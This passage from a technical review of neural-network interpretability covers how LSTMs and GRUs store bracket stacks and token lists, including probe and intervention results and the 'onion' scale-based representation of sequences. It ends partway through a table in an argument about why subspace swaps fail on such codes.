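Four-unit LSTMs did learn an easier version of the task, in which they only had to predict the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string. This does not require a stack, because only one bracket is still open at that point, and its type is the one with more opening than closing brackets. The cell states again suggested that the networks were counting.

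Bhattamishra and colleagues got much better results than Suzgun on the full task. They also trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and required a correct prediction at every step, but they tried about 56 combinations of settings, with up to 256 units. They attribute the difference to this search and report that even eight units could be enough at the training length. Their scores are averages over the five best settings, so the scores show what an LSTM can learn rather than what a typical run produces.

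They then repeated the experiment with no string deeper than 10, in training or testing. The percentages of correct strings were:

| Depth | Length | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2–50 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Unrestricted | 52–100 | 75.1 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| At most 10 | 2–50 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| At most 10 | 52–100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| At most 10 | 102–150 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 87.0 |

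The networks failed on a quarter of the longer Dyck-2 strings when depth had no limit and on almost none when it did, so most of the difficulty comes from depth rather than length. In a third experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on depths up to 15 and tested on depths of 16 to 20, keeping all strings within 100 symbols. Accuracy fell gradually as depth increased.

Every prediction had to include exactly the permitted symbols, so a network that also allowed a wrong bracket was marked wrong even on a valid string. Bhattamishra and colleagues also had a trained LSTM generate every string it considered valid up to a length of 10. It produced all 1,619 Dyck-2 strings and no others, although strings that short cannot be more than five brackets deep.

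Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their slot construction requires, with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million training tokens, the average error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.0001 in every case, including on strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 types and a depth of 5, there are about 34 billion possible full stacks, far more than the training data could contain, so the LSTM, which had 100 units in that case, must have learned something more systematic than a separate response to each stack.

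### Probes for depth and for stack items

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict stack depth from the cell state of an LSTM trained on Dyck-2. The probe was correct at every step of every test string. But it had a hidden layer of 32 units, so its success does not show that the cell state encodes depth linearly, as a counter would.

A linear probe for depth would have helped to distinguish between the possible codes. With slots, the depth is the number of active units, which a linear probe can compute as a sum, and the index design stores the depth as a counter. The fraction q also determines the depth, but no linear readout of q can recover it, because depth does not consistently rise or fall as q increases. For example, stacks of one or two brackets have the values 0.25, 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.75, 0.8125 and 0.9375, and their depths are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2. A probe with a hidden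 layer can succeed on all three codes, so its success would not distinguish them.

A successful depth probe also does not show that the network uses the depth. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) could read depth from small transformers trained on brackets, but removing the directions their probe found barely changed the predictions. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its opening partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the depth directions help direct this attention, so the transformers may make some use of depth.

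A recurrent network cannot look back at the opening bracket as a transformer can, so any LSTM that reliably closes nested brackets must store the contents of the stack in its state. How it encodes them is an open question. To study this, Bhattamishra and colleagues used ten linear readouts of the hidden state, one for each stack position, to predict whether that position held a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. The readouts also worked on strings of 52 to 150 symbols, although the training strings had at most 50.

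However, the LSTM was trained on bracket prediction and the readouts together, with a small penalty for readout errors, so training directly rewarded it for making every stack item linearly readable. The experiment shows that an LSTM can store a stack in this form, but an LSTM trained only to predict brackets might store it differently.

The effect of depth on accuracy is also ambiguous. A network with one slot per level would fail abruptly when it ran out of slots, whereas one that stores the stack as a fraction would fail gradually as it lost precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw a gradual decline, which fits the fraction slightly better, but averaging several networks that each fail abruptly at a different depth would produce the same curve. They suggest that limited precision or an unstable encoding may be the cause, but describe the mechanism as "not entirely clear".

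Network size rules out only some ways of storing the stack. With two bracket types, Hewitt's slots would give an eight-unit LSTM four levels, so success on more deeply nested strings would require a more compact code. Using a single unit per level, with the values −1, 0 and 1, would double the number of levels without encoding the stack as a fraction.

None of these LSTM experiments swapped part of the state between runs, which would be a more direct test. If an LSTM uses slots, copying one slot from another run should change only one open bracket.

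## Storing a sequence at decreasing scales

A stack returns its newest item first, which suits matching brackets. To repeat a list in its original order, a network needs the oldest item first, so the oldest item should have the largest multiplier. Csordás and colleagues study this case with a repeat task, in which the network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a start marker, and then has to output the tokens in the same order.

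### A sum of layers

An onion representation is a state of the form

```
h = s_1 x_1 + s_2 x_2 + ... + s_L x_L,    s_j = γ^(j-1)
```

Here x_j is the vector for the j-th token and depends only on which token it is. Its scale, s_j, depends only on the position j, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In a trained network each coordinate can have its own scale, but one number per position is enough to show how the code works.

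Take three tokens with perpendicular vectors, a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and let γ be 0.4. The scales are then 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence b, a, b puts 0.4 on a and 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 on b, which gives the state (0.4, 1.16, 0). The largest entry names the first token. Subtracting that token at its own scale exposes the second, and so on:

| Step | State | Largest entry | Subtract |
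|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1.16, 0) | b | 1 × b |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.16, 0) | a | 0.4 × a |
| 3 | (0, 0.16, 0) | b | 0.16 × b |

The first step removes only 1 from the entry for b and leaves the 0.16 that belongs to the third position. Repeated tokens therefore cause no problem, even though their values add up in the same coordinate.

Psychologists have long used a similar procedure to model how people recall short lists. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes a model in which each item has its own node, and the most active node is read out first and then inhibits itself. Models of this kind usually suppress a recalled item completely. The model in *Can activated long-term memory maintain serial order information?* sets the item's activation to −999 so that it cannot be recalled again. A model with that rule would fail to recall the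 second b in the sequence b, a, b.

### Reading needs feedback and a fixed order

Peeling requires autoregressive decoding. In a GRU, the classifier that picks the largest entry sits outside the recurrent update. When that choice is fed back as the next input, the update receives a clean copy of the token and can subtract it. Without this feedback, the update would have to identify the token from the mixed state. The update must also track the step, because it has to subtract the same token at scale 1 in the first step and at scale 0.16 in the third.

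Feedback also means that one mistake can cause others. Suppose the stored sequence is b, a, b and the network wrongly outputs a first. Subtracting a at scale 1 leaves (−0.6, 1.16, 0), so the second output is b instead of a.

The network must decode the tokens in order. To find the third token, it must first identify and remove the other two. If each position had its own subspace, a readout could decode the third token directly. Csordás and colleagues accept the sequential decoding as a limitation, and consider the code well suited to repeating a list forwards or backwards but not to looking up arbitrary positions.

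### Why the ratio must stay below one half

Peeling works only if the next token always has the largest entry. The worst case is a list in which all the later tokens are the same, because their layers then pile up on one coordinate. For the first token, with scale 1, the later layers add up to less than

```
γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ / (1 - γ)
```

The later layers together are at most γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the current one, and this ratio is at most 1 when γ is no larger than 0.5. After each subtraction the same comparison applies, with every scale multiplied by γ. Csordás and colleagues choose a γ below 0.5 for this reason. With γ = 0.4, the later layers together never exceed two thirds of the current one, however long the list is.

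At γ = 0.6, the method fails on the sequence a, b, b, b. The entry for a is 1, but the entry for b is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the first output is b instead of a. Continuing to subtract at the planned scales gives the full output b, a, a, b.

Short lists tolerate a somewhat larger ratio because fewer of the smaller terms can add up. The limit is about 0.618 for three tokens, 0.544 for four and 0.501 for nine. At the limit for three tokens, γ + γ² equals 1, so a, b, b and b, a, a both put 1 on each coordinate. The two lists then have the same state, and no readout can distinguish them. The failure at 0.6 is less serious because the state for a, b, b, b still differs from that of every other list of four a's and b's. A more elaborate readout could identify the list, but picking the largest entry does not.

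### How a GRU can set the scales

A GRU has no separate multiplier for each position, but its update gate can produce one. Suppose the candidate at each step is simply the current token's vector, which the network can arrange by keeping the reset gate near 0. The update is then h_j = (1 − z_j) h_{j−1} + z_j x_j. A token enters with weight z_j, and every later step multiplies that weight by one minus the later gate. After L tokens, token j has the weight

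```
w_j = z_j (1 - z_{j+1}) (1 - z_{j+2}) ... (1 - z_L)
```

Most of these factors cancel in the ratio between neighboring tokens, which leaves

```
w_{j+1} / w_j = z_{j+1} / ( z_j (1 - z_{j+1}) )
```

Setting this ratio to γ and solving for the next gate gives

```
z_{j+1} = γ z_j / (1 + γ z_j)
```

With γ = 0.4 and a first gate of 0.9, the second gate is 0.36/1.36 = 0.265, the third is 0.096 and the fourth is 0.037. A gate that stays at 0.5 has a very different effect:

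| Token | Closing gate | Weight after four tokens | Constant gate | Weight after four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.576 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The closing gate makes each token's weight 0.4 times the previous token's. Further tokens shrink all four weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them do not depend on the length of the list. With a constant gate, the newest token would always have the largest weight, and peeling would return the list in reverse order, as with a stack stored as a fraction.

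The gate must close quickly enough to preserve the order of the tokens. If its values follow the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, every token gets the same weight, so the state is a plain average and the order is lost.

The required gates also imply that the GRU keeps track of position. The four gates in the table correspond to sigmoid inputs of about 2.2, −1.0, −2.2 and −3.3, and each further token lowers the input by a little over 0.9. So even this code, which stores the tokens by scale, may need a small counter to set the scales. A GRU can implement such a counter because the count only has to reach nine.

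The same gate can also remove a layer during output. If the token just produced has weight w in the state and the candidate is now −x for that token, a gate of w/(1 + w) cancels its layer exactly. For the first token in the table this is 0.576/1.576 = 0.366. The other layers shrink to 63% of their size but keep their ratios, and the next gate is 0.128. The change of sign is difficult because the GRUs in the repeat task use the same weights for reading and for output, and with fixed gates a token always pushes the candidate in the same direction. The reset or update gate therefore has to respond differently in the two phases.

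State-space models are much closer to the constant gate. Their gates depend only on the current input, so in the first layer a long run of identical tokens gets the same gate at every step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that when all the decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, a token's influence on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with distance. They also trained Mamba to classify images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise on the last 32 pixels reduced its accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise on the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. The proof does not cover GRUs, whose gates also depend on their state. This dependence lets a GRU close its gate as a list goes on and keep the first token largest.

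### A toy model with fixed scales

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that uses the code in its pure form. Written so that each token comes off at the scale at which it went on, the model works as follows:

```
s_j = 0.4^(j-1)

reading token j:    h ← h + s_j x_j
output step j:      y_j = the token with the highest score in W h + b
                    h ← h - s_j x(y_j)
```

The model follows a fixed rule for the scales and stores the current scale outside h. A real recurrent network has to fit the current scale and the contents of h into a single state. Training sets only the token vectors x and the readout parameters W and b. All five training runs, each from a different random start, reached perfect accuracy on validation sequences.

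This confirms that an ordinary linear readout can pick out the dominant token and that suitable token vectors are easy to learn. The designers supplied the scales, so the result is not evidence that a GRU would find them by itself. Csordás and colleagues looked for that evidence in the gates and states of trained GRUs.

### Fewer directions

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network stores a list this way, instead of giving each position its own subspace, because doing so takes fewer directions. With separate subspaces, "b in first place" and "b in second place" need different directions, so 30 tokens and nine positions require 30 × 9 = 270. (The paper gives the number as 300.) Their small GRUs have only 48 or 64 dimensions. The onion code needs 30 directions, which fit into either state at right angles. A tenth position would use the same directions at a smaller scale.

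The argument is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the 270 directions do not have to be perpendicular. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyzes recurrent networks that store a list as a sum of nearly perpendicular vectors. At each step, a fixed matrix turns the whole state without changing its length, so a token's direction depends on how long ago it arrived. To read the token from three steps back, the network undoes three turns and picks the best-matching token vector. The network can read any position this way, but the other tokens add noise to the comparison.

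With 64 dimensions, that noise is considerable. For a list of nine tokens, the formula that Frady and colleagues derive for random vectors gives a signal-to-noise ratio of √(64/9), or about 2.7. At that ratio, with 30 possible tokens, about 72% of tokens would be read correctly. If errors were independent, only about one list in 20 would be read without any errors.

Training can find better directions than random ones. For example, five units with values of −1 or 1 can distinguish 32 tokens, so nine positions would fit into 45 units. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received no feedback during output and so could not peel. These networks repeated every list correctly with 64 units and averaged 88% with 48 units, compared with 95% for 48-unit GRUs with feedback. A 64-dimensional state therefore has enough room for a solution other than the onion code, although the onion code uses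 fewer directions, which may make it easier for small networks to learn.

### The cost in precision

The onion code uses fewer directions by relying on finer differences in size. With γ = 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4^8, or about 0.00066. A coordinate that holds both the first and ninth layers needs about 11 binary digits after the point. Each further position requires another 1.3 digits.

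A ratio closer to 0.5 needs fewer digits but leaves less room for error when the first token is read. For nine positions, the trade-off is:

| γ | Ninth scale | Binary digits | Smallest lead of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00007 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.00066 | 11 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 8 | 0.004 |

The last column is the difference between the first token's entry and the largest total that the other eight can reach on another coordinate.

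Subtraction has to be just as precise. If the network removes only 99% of the first layer, the remaining 0.01 is as large as the sixth layer and hides everything after it. To keep the ninth token readable at γ = 0.4, the error in removing the first token must be less than one part in 1,500. The readout's constants matter too, since by the last step a difference of 0.001 between two tokens' constants would be larger than the token's signal.

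In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is not a problem for nine positions. Even the layer for a nineteenth token, 0.4^18, would still change a coordinate that holds 1. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in machine learning, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so its values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Adding the eighth or ninth layer to a coordinate that holds 1 therefore changes nothing. Rounding also turns 1.4 into 1.3984, an error more than twice the size of the ninth layer, which is 0.00066. That layer survives only on an otherwise empty coordinate, so if each token had one coordinate, a list that begins and ends with the same token would lose its last item.

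Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that GRUs easily learned to use the code in this 16-bit format. They suspect that the networks store the same information in several coordinates, which then work as an ensemble. Rounding a single value near 1 typically introduces an error of about 0.002, and averaging over 64 coordinates with independent errors would reduce it to about 0.0003, less than half the size of the ninth layer. It is unclear how many tokens a GRU could store this way.

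## Evidence for scale-based storage in small GRUs

To find out whether training alone can produce decreasing scales, Csordás and colleagues took the GRUs trained on the repeat task and studied the state each one reached at the end of the list. They examined the update gates' behavior, tried to replace single tokens in the stored list, and trained probes to read the whole list from the state.

### The task and the networks

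The lists had random lengths, and tokens could repeat. The training set had a million lists, and the test set had 5,000 that did not appear in training. A million random lists cover all 930 possible lists of one or two tokens and nearly all of the 27,000 lists of three, so the test set can hardly have included lists this short. There are about 20 trillion possible lists of nine tokens, so a network could not do well on the test by memorizing the training set.

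Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six widths, from 48 to 1,024 units, with five runs at each width. Training penalized errors only after the start marker, not during reading. On average, the 48-unit networks repeated 95% of the test lists without a mistake, the 64-unit networks 97%, and all the wider ones 100%.

The experiments used GRUs rather than LSTMs because a GRU has only one state vector to edit. The first hypothesis was that each position had its own subspace. A search for such subspaces failed on the 48- and 64-unit networks, and the next analysis was of the gates.

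### Gradual and sharp gate closing

In the 64-unit GRU, all the update gates closed gradually and together as the list went on. In the 1,024-unit GRU, each gate closed abruptly, and different gates closed at different positions. This pattern was the same on every list.

A unit keeps its value once its update gate has closed, so the two patterns store a list very differently. The table gives the weight of each of four tokens in a unit's final value if the candidate depends only on the current token:

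| Gate pattern | Gate at tokens 1 to 4 | Final weight of tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, closes after token 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Sharp, closes after token 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Gradual | 0.900, 0.265, 0.096, 0.037 | 0.576, 0.231, 0.092, 0.037 |

A unit that closes sharply after the second token keeps only that token. Units that close at the same point together form a separate slot, much like the slots for open brackets in an LSTM. A unit that closes gradually keeps some of every token and stores the earliest at the largest scale.

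The plots suggested the onion representation but could not confirm it, because a gate can close gradually without preserving the order of the tokens. The candidate may also depend on the old state, in which case the gates alone do not determine how much of each token remains. A better test is to change the state according to the onion code and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Replacing one token at its own scale

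To replace the token at position j in an onion representation, it should be enough to subtract the old token's vector and add the new one's, both at the scale for that position. Csordás and colleagues write this edit as

```
s_j   = g γ^j + β j + b
h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new - x_old)
```

The terms have the following roles:

- x_old and x_new are the vectors for the old and new tokens. The researchers learn one vector for each of the 30 symbols, from scratch, and use it at every position. These are not the vectors that the GRU receives as input.
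- γ^j is the exponential part of the scale, and g sets its overall size. With g = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, it gives 1, 0.4 and 0.16 for the first three positions.
- β j is the linear part, which changes the scale by the same amount at each position, and b is a constant.

Each dimension of the state has its own g, γ, β and b, so the scale can shrink at different rates in different dimensions. This makes the edit more flexible than the toy model, which has one number for each position.

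The GRU stays frozen. Training adjusts the token vectors and scale parameters so that the GRU, starting from the edited state, outputs the original list with only the chosen token changed. At width 64, the edit has 34 × 64 = 2,176 learned numbers, too few to store a separate vector for every token at every position, which would take 270 × 64 = 17,280.

In the earlier example with perpendicular vectors for a, b and c, the list b, a, b has the state (0.4, 1.16, 0). Changing its second token to c means adding 0.4 × (c − a), or (−0.4, 0, 0.4), which gives (0, 1.16, 0.4), the state for b, c, b. The difference must be added at the right scale. Adding it at scale 1 gives (−0.6, 1.16, 1), and peeling that state yields b, c, c, because too much of c remains after the second step.

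The edit worked at every width:

| Width | Lists repeated correctly | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

This result is striking for the two smallest networks because swapping subspaces between runs succeeded in at most 1% of cases. The edit depends only on the position and the two tokens, not on the other tokens or the length of the list. If it works, each token must contribute to the state in nearly the same way regardless of what surrounds it, as in a sum.

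At width 64, the edit is about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network itself. Some of the gap may arise because the edit ignores the length of the list, while every later token slightly shrinks the earlier ones. With the gradually closing gate in the first table, the first token's weight is 0.66 in a list of two, 0.58 in a list of four and 0.56 in a list of nine. A fixed scale for the first position that suits long lists is therefore too small for short ones.

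To test whether trained edits succeed merely because they have many adjustable numbers, Csordás and colleagues fixed both γ and β at 1 and trained the rest as before. Only 21% of edits succeeded. The scale in this control is g + b + j, so it still depends on position. For example, if g + b is −10, its size falls from 9 at the first position to 1 at the ninth. The token vectors can also rescale each dimension by a constant, so the scale can rise or fall along almost any straight line. But a scale that changes linearly cannot shrink by the same factor at every step, as the onion code requires. The drop from 87% to 21% is therefore evidence that the scale declines roughly exponentially, not just that it depends on position.

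### Why the edit also works on wide networks

In the table, the edit has its highest success rates on the 512- and 1,024-unit networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the onion code.

Csordás and colleagues attribute this to a pattern the gates share at every width. The gates start open, then close together or one after another, and do not reopen during the list. A formula in which scales change steadily with position can approximate this pattern fairly well, even when the real gates close sharply.

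The imitation is best for the first position. A unit that closes after the first token needs a scale of 1 at position one and 0 everywhere else, and an exponential with a very small γ matches this almost exactly. A unit that closes after the third token needs a scale of 1 at position three and 0 everywhere else. The formula can't produce this spike, because with a positive γ its curve can change direction only once. At best it gives a broad hump around position three, so editing the second or fourth token also disturbs this unit. Csordás and colleagues suggest that dimensions with different rates of decay compensate for one another. A wide network has enough units for this, since 1,024 units leave more than 100 for each of nine positions, and the decoder can tolerate small errors in many of them.

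The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis. One way to check it would be to compare the scales that the edit learns for each unit with the token weights implied by that unit's gates. If it is right, the learned scales should match the spikes closely in a small network and look like blurred versions of them in a wide one.

### Reading the list from the state

Csordás and colleagues trained five probes on the final states of the frozen GRUs to test what a decoder needs to read the list. They counted a prediction as correct only if the whole list was right.

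The linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer predicted all nine positions at once. Two other probes were new GRUs that started from the stored state and produced one token at a time. One received its own previous output as input at each step, like the original network, and the other received no feedback.

The last probe explicitly decodes the onion encoding one token at a time. At each step, a small classifier picks a token from the current vector, and the probe subtracts that token's learned vector, multiplied by the scale for that position. The scales have the same form as in the edit. The classifier first rescales its input to a standard size, which made training much faster, probably because the remainder shrinks so much as tokens are subtracted.

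At width 64, the average scores were:

| Probe | Correct lists |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1% |
| One hidden layer | 4% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% |
| New GRU with feedback | 98% |
| Peeling | 97% |

The state clearly contains the list, since two of the probes recover it almost every time. The linear probe's failure fits the onion code, in which a linear readout can find the first token but not the ones beneath it. Because the score covers whole lists, the linear probe may still have read some early tokens correctly. Adding a hidden layer makes the probe nonlinear but helps very little, since the probe still has to separate up to nine onion layers in a single step.

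The two new GRUs give the clearest comparison because they differ only in whether each output token is fed back as input. This feedback raises the score from 25% to 98%, so the small networks store lists in a form that is far easier to read with feedback. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation, which is slightly too strong given the 25% score.

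### Networks trained without feedback

The probe results don't establish whether a 64-unit state is too small to hold a list that a linear probe can read. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs without feedback, giving them only a blank padding token at each output step, and these models help answer that question.

At width 64, a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists from their states, compared with 1% for the networks with feedback. The probe with a hidden layer recovered 95%, and a new GRU without feedback recovered 98%. A 64-unit state is therefore large enough for a code that is mostly readable in one linear step, and the linear probe can find such a code when it exists.

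Feedback also changes how the results depend on width:

| Width | Linear probe, with feedback | Linear probe, without feedback | Onion edit, with feedback | Onion edit, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 31% | 83% | 24% |
| 64 | 1% | 89% | 87% | 41% |
| 128 | 31% | 98% | 89% | 76% |
| 256 | 89% | 100% | 91% | 92% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 94% | 98% |

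Networks with feedback need 256 units before a linear probe can recover their lists as well as it does from 64-unit networks without feedback. The change with network size is gradual. At 128 units with feedback, the linear probe recovers about a third of the lists and a new GRU decoder without feedback recovers 86%, so these networks seem to use something between the two codes.

The edit is most informative in narrow networks. At width 64, it succeeds in 87% of cases with feedback and 41% without, even though the networks without feedback make no errors before the edit. This fits the explanation based on gates. The formula for the scales can describe gates that close gradually and together, but not every pattern a network might learn, and a 64-unit network has few spare units to compensate for the mismatch. At 256 units and above, the edit works equally well with and without feedback, so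 its success is only weak evidence about the code. The figures for 48 units without feedback are harder to interpret because those networks repeated only 88% of lists on average and varied considerably between runs.

The peeling probe distinguishes the codes less well than the edit. It recovers 96% of lists from the 64-unit networks without feedback, almost the same as the 97% with feedback, and 100% at every larger width. It can succeed on separate slots because each dimension has its own scale. Suppose the list ab has the state (1, 0, 0, 1), with one slot in the first two coordinates and another in the last two. If the scale for position one is 1 in the first slot and 0 in the second, subtracting a leaves (0, 0, 0, 1). The classifier then only has to learn to read the first nonempty slot. So although a high score is expected under the onion code, it doesn't rule out separate subspaces.

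The case for scale-based storage in the 48- and 64-unit networks therefore depends on four results together: the gates close gradually, the edit works, the linear probe fails, and a new decoder needs feedback. The 64-unit networks without feedback serve as a control of the same size. In these networks, the linear probe succeeds, a new decoder does not need feedback, and the edit scores much lower.

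This control also shows that a narrow state is not enough to produce the onion code. The decoder must also receive the token it has just produced, so that it can remove that token before reading the next. Csordás and colleagues emphasize the shortage of directions when explaining why small networks use the code, but the two sets of 64-unit networks have the same number of dimensions, store the same lists, and differ only in feedback.

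Accuracy does not explain the choice at width 64 either, since the networks with feedback repeated 97% of lists and those without it repeated 100%. Training apparently settled on the onion code even though a slightly more accurate solution was available. Learning to close all the gates at the same time may be easier than learning to close them at nine different points, but the experiment did not test this. At width 48, where the networks with feedback did better, the shortage of directions is a more convincing explanation.

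### Compression in larger models

Another fair objection is that a 64-unit GRU storing lists of nine random tokens is very different from the networks people use. Even on this task, the onion code disappears at larger widths, so it may be peculiar to networks with too little capacity.

Csordás and colleagues reply that a network's capacity should be judged relative to its task, and that their small networks had a small problem to solve. A large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in its residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, so it may be under as much pressure to compress as a small GRU. The researchers suspect that LSTMs, state-space models and transformers can learn similar codes, but they did not test any of these.

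The control experiment weakens the argument that limited space explains the onion code. If limited space were sufficient, the 64-unit networks without feedback should have learned the code too. A larger model would need a reason to read the stored items in a fixed order and a way to remove each one before reading the next.

Transformers have less need for scale-based storage when they copy a list, because they can attend to the original tokens. If several items must share one vector, a later layer could in principle subtract what an earlier layer identified. But this would take at least one layer per item, whereas a GRU can remove one token at every output step.

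State-space models resemble GRUs, and Csordás and colleagues had them in mind when they chose to study GRUs. Their first layer cannot gradually close its gates over a run of identical tokens, but a second layer could if the first layer counted positions and passed on the count.

Later work has done little to settle these questions. Momeni and colleagues applied the edit to an LSTM that repeats English words. It worked far better than swapping subspaces, but scale alone did not fully describe the code. Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis lists the onion representation only for GRUs. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of it in a state-space model or a transformer.

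There is some evidence that magnitude matters in transformers, but it concerns the length of the whole vector. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the effects of changing the direction and the length of hidden vectors in Pythia, a family of language models, with both changes moving the vectors equally far. The two changes impaired different abilities, but other model families behaved differently. This result is compatible with many uses of length, most of them unrelated to storing a list.

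An onion representation would respond to a change in length in a more specific way. If the toy model's state becomes 10% longer, subtracting the first token at scale 1 leaves a residue of 0.1. The second and third layers, at 0.44 and 0.176, are larger than this residue, but the fourth, at 0.07, is smaller. The model would therefore output the first three tokens correctly and then repeat the first token in fourth place.

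## Why swapping subspaces fails on scale-based storage

Csordás and colleagues searched their GRUs for a separate subspace for each position, but the search failed at 48 and 64 units. This failure alone is weak evidence that no such subspaces exist, because the method may have missed them. For an onion representation, however, a short calculation shows that they don't exist.

### Learning a subspace for each position

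In ordinary DAS, the researcher decides how many coordinates to swap. In the repeat task, nine positions share one state, and they may need different amounts of space, since every list has a first token but few have a ninth. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained a rotation together with an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one of the nine positions or to none. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the list's length.

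Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it can't directly learn all-or-nothing assignments. The experiment used a standard workaround, the Gumbel-softmax, which randomly picks one option for each coordinate, weighted by learned scores, but computes the gradient as if it had used a mixture of the options. The GRU's weights stayed frozen.

To build each example, they started from the list that the GRU should output after the swap and selected each position with a probability of one half. The base had random tokens at the selected positions, and the source had random tokens everywhere else. With positions 1 and 3 selected, an example might look like this:

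| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | f | a | g | b |
| Source | c | h | d | k |
| Intended output | c | a | d | b |

A swap counted as successful only if the whole output was right, so it failed if it missed c or d or if it brought h or k along.

### Single tokens and neighboring pairs

After the single-token swaps failed below 512 units, Csordás and colleagues tried a second hypothesis, that the GRUs store pairs of neighboring tokens. The success rates of both kinds of swap were:

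| Width | Single tokens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Pairs would help a network that receives its own output as input. If the list c, a, d, b is stored as the pairs ca, ad and db, the network can output a, find the pair that begins with a, and output d next. This is not enough when tokens repeat. In a, d, a, b, two pairs begin with a, so the network needs another way to choose between them. Csordás and colleagues, whose GRUs handled repeated tokens, acknowledge this gap.

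Replacing one token in a pair code means replacing two pairs. To change the third token of a four-token list, the swap has to copy the pairs for positions 2–3 and 3–4, so the source must match the intended output at positions 2, 3 and 4. The researchers changed only one token per test, because changing half the list would have replaced nearly every pair.

This makes the pair test easier than the single-token test, which typically replaced several tokens. If a swap replaced three tokens and errors were independent, the 18% at width 256 would correspond to about 56% per token. That is still far below 97%, so the number of replaced tokens does not explain the difference. It also does not explain why the smallest networks failed the pair test, which replaced only one token.

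The middle widths thus seem to store each token in coordinates it shares with its neighbors, but this need not be a code for pairs. Suppose one group of units holds the first token at full scale and the second at 0.3, and the next group holds the second token at full scale and the third at 0.3. Copying both groups replaces the second token completely. It also copies parts of the neighboring tokens, but this does no harm because the source has the same neighbors. Copying only the second group would leave the old second token in the first group at a scale of 0.3. Gates that close over two or three steps would produce this overlap.

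Results from GRUs trained without feedback give some support to the overlap explanation. These networks cannot use their last output to look up the next pair. At 64 units, pair swaps worked in 95% of cases and single-token swaps in 37%.

### Why no projection can replace one layer

Every subspace swap, whether it uses a rotation or a more flexible linear map, has the form

```
h_new = h_base + P (h_source - h_base)
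```

For a rotation R, P is RᵀΠR, where Π keeps the coordinates chosen for the swap. For an invertible linear map X, like the one Grant and colleagues used for counts, P is X⁻¹ΠX. In both cases, P is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The projection is orthogonal when the map is a rotation, but it need not be orthogonal for other invertible linear maps.

Take the earlier two-token code, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and scales 1 and 0.4. The base is ba, with state (0.4, 1), and the source is ab, with state (1, 0.4). Copying the first token from the source should give aa, whose state is (1.4, 0):

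```
change needed:        (1.4, 0) - (0.4, 1)  =  (1, -1)
source minus base:    (1, 0.4) - (0.4, 1)  =  (0.6, -0.6)
```

The projection P would have to multiply (0.6, −0.6) by 5/3. But applying a projection twice must give the same result as applying it once, so any factor by which it scales a vector must equal its own square, which allows only 0 and 1. With a factor of 0 the state remains ba, and with a factor of 1 it becomes ab. The difference between source and base is too small because the two tokens changed in opposite directions, so the second layer cancels 0.4 of the first.

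This proof requires the edited state to be exactly the state for aa, but a decoder can still output aa when the state is somewhat wrong. For example, a slanted projection can turn (0.6, −0.6) into (1.6, −0.4), which moves the base to (2, 0.6). The toy model then picks a, subtracts it to leave (1, 0.6), and picks a again, which gives the correct output.

The same projection then fails on other swaps. The toy model's choices depend only on the first coordinate minus the second, so what matters is the factor by which P multiplies that difference. For replacing the first token, different combinations of base and source need different factors:

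| Base | Source | Intended output | Exact factor | Factors that give the right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | ab | aa | 1.67 | above 1.33 |
| ba | aa | aa | 1 | above 0.8 |
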